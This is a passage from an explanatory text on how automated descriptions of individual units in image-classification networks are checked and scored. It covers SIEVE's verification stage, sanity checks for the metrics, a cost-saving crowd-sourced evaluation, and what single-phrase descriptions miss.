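To check the procedure, Kopf and colleagues applied it to output units, whose correct description is the class name. For a ResNet-18, the correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 and random names 0.47, where 0.5 means no difference. Generated images activated these units slightly more than real photographs of the same class, but the ranges largely overlapped. The methods they compared generally produced less accurate descriptions for lower layers.

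Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, made a similar test part of the method itself, so that a description that fails never reaches the user. Their procedure, SIEVE, has three stages:

1. Select. Divide the 99th percentile of a unit's activations by the median. If the ratio is below 10, the unit has no clear preference and gets no description.
2. Hypothesise. Take the unit's 20 strongest images, crop them to the active region, and group similar crops. For each group, let CLIP choose the two best phrases from a list.
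3. Verify. Generate images from each phrase and measure the activation rate, which is the share of images that push the unit above its usual top 1%. Drop phrases whose rate is below the average.

For one unit of a ResNet-18, this produced "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". Their activation rates were 0.98 and 0.26, so only the first was kept.

On the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, SIEVE's phrases had a mean activation rate of 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect. Much of this gap arises because SIEVE's verification stage removes the phrases with the lowest rates, which necessarily raises the average of the rest. Without that stage, the mean was 72.9%, which is a fairer figure to compare with 57.9%, though SIEVE still had the advantage of skipping units without a clear preference.

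The test also depends on which images the generator can produce. For a network trained on satellite images, which look quite different from the generated pictures, SIEVE's rate fell to 75.5% and CLIP-Dissect's to 43.2%.

### Scores that miss a wrong description

A generated image shows whether the described thing activates the unit, but not what else activates it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this problem using six photographs (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a unit that responds to pets. In the table, recall is the share of activating images that fit the description, and precision is the share of fitting images that activate the unit.

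| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a filter detects pets, the label "animal" is too general but has the same recall as "pet", while "dog" and "cat" are too specific but have the same precision as "pet". Only IoU identifies the right label, because it is higher for "pet" than for the other three.

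Both weaknesses affect common tests. A test that shows people a unit's strongest images and asks whether a description fits them measures only recall. SIEVE's activation rate is a form of precision, so "dog" would pass as a description of the pet unit.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks. Both start from a description that is known to fit the unit, together with a list of the images it applies to:

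- Missing labels: remove half of the images from the list at random, as if the description were too specific.
- Extra labels: add random images until the list is twice as long, as if it were too general.

A sound metric should give the altered list a lower score. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics on real units from vision and language models and on ideal units that match a concept perfectly. A metric passed if its score fell noticeably in more than 90% of cases in every test. The five that passed were correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), and the area under the precision-recall curve.

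Most of the other metrics failed because they handle rare concepts badly. Suppose a unit is active on 10 of 10,000 images and the description fits exactly those 10. If the description also fit 10 wrong images, accuracy would fall only from 100% to 99.9%, since the other 9,980 images still count as correct, while IoU would fall from 1 to 0.5. The metrics that passed give little or no weight to the thousands of images where the unit is inactive and the concept is absent, or they adjust for how common each is.

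Both of CoSy's scores failed the missing-labels check. Correlation failed the extra-labels check when the researchers computed it on a sample of half strong activations and half random images, a common way to save money. Among the metrics that passed, correlation was the best at picking the right description for units whose function is known. Cosine similarity came second, but it changes with a unit's average activation, which makes it less dependable. Passing the checks is a minimum requirement and doesn't prove a metric is good.

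### Asking people about all activations

Measuring correlation with human judgements requires people to check every image in a dataset for the described concept. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimate that this would cost about $600 for each description of a unit. They made it affordable in two ways.

The first is importance sampling. If a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 images, a random sample of 90 images has a 91% chance of containing none of them. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore sampled images more often when the unit's activation and a SigLIP prediction suggested they would affect the correlation, and gave these images less weight to compensate. This reduced the number of ratings by a factor of about 30.

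The second step deals with raters' mistakes. Raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which matters a lot for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 1% of images and one rater says that it is present, Bayes' rule gives a probability of only 6% that the rater is right. If two raters agree that it is present, the probability is 31%. Combining the votes with SigLIP's estimate for each image, instead of the flat 1%, reduced the cost by another factor of five. The whole study cost $720, compared with an estimated $108,000 for the same accuracy without these steps.

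The study covered 100 units in each of two networks and allowed each method one concept or description per unit. INVERT, the only method in the table not described above, chooses the class label that best separates strong from weak activations. These are the average correlations when the votes are combined without SigLIP's estimates:

| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.151 |
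| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.123 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.067 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.094 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.077 |

All the scores rose with SigLIP's estimates. Linear Explanations stayed first on both networks, and CLIP-Dissect came second on both, though it is third on the ResNet in the table. MILAN and Network Dissection had done worse in an automated first round and did not reach the human study.

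Surprisingly, the methods built on large language models did no better than a word list. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that these methods focus on the strongest activations, which makes their descriptions too specific, and that their quality varies more from unit to unit. MAIA was also expensive, at about $65 for 100 units of the ResNet.

The ranking warrants caution because two of the researchers, Oikarinen and Weng, developed both leading methods. Linear Explanations is also the only method fitted to the full range of activations, an advantage when methods are scored by correlation. The language models behind MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect date from 2024, and much stronger ones exist now. Oikarinen and colleagues also expect such methods to do better on sparse autoencoder features, which tend to have one meaning each.

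The low scores are more informative than the ranking of the methods. The best method's correlation of 0.178 means that its description accounts for about 3% of the variation in a unit's activation. Rater errors lower the figure somewhat, but a single phrase evidently captures very little of what these units do.

### What a correct description leaves out

Oikarinen and Weng found that weaker activations account for most of a unit's effect in a ResNet-50. They set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on every image. The 15 images that activate a unit most, which are all that MILAN uses, accounted for an average of 0.26% of the unit's total effect. The top 100, which CLIP-Dissect uses, accounted for 1.5%, and the top tenth of all images for only 31%. Each of the top 15 images matters about nine times as much as an average image, but there are too few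 of them to account for much of the total.

A unit's weaker activations can also have a different meaning from its strongest ones. One unit near the end of the network responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so the description "skiing" fits its strongest images but misses the animals. A weighted sum of concepts can include both. Even with more than four concepts per unit on average, though, sums based on image labels reached a correlation of only 0.29 in the automated test on ResNet-50, which means they explained about 9% of the variation.

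Sums also can't express every pattern. Hernandez and colleagues show a unit that responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone. A sum that weights grass and animals equally would predict half of the full response to a meadow without animals, but the unit doesn't respond to one. A phrase based on what activates a unit also omits what suppresses it.

Even a perfect description of when a unit activates would not show how the network uses the activation. Two units could both be accurately described as "cat eyes" even though the output layer gives one a weight of 2 for "tabby" and the other a weight of −2. When Ji and colleagues ablated a unit in a ResNet-50 that responds to cats' eyes, the network lost accuracy mainly on cats and their relatives.
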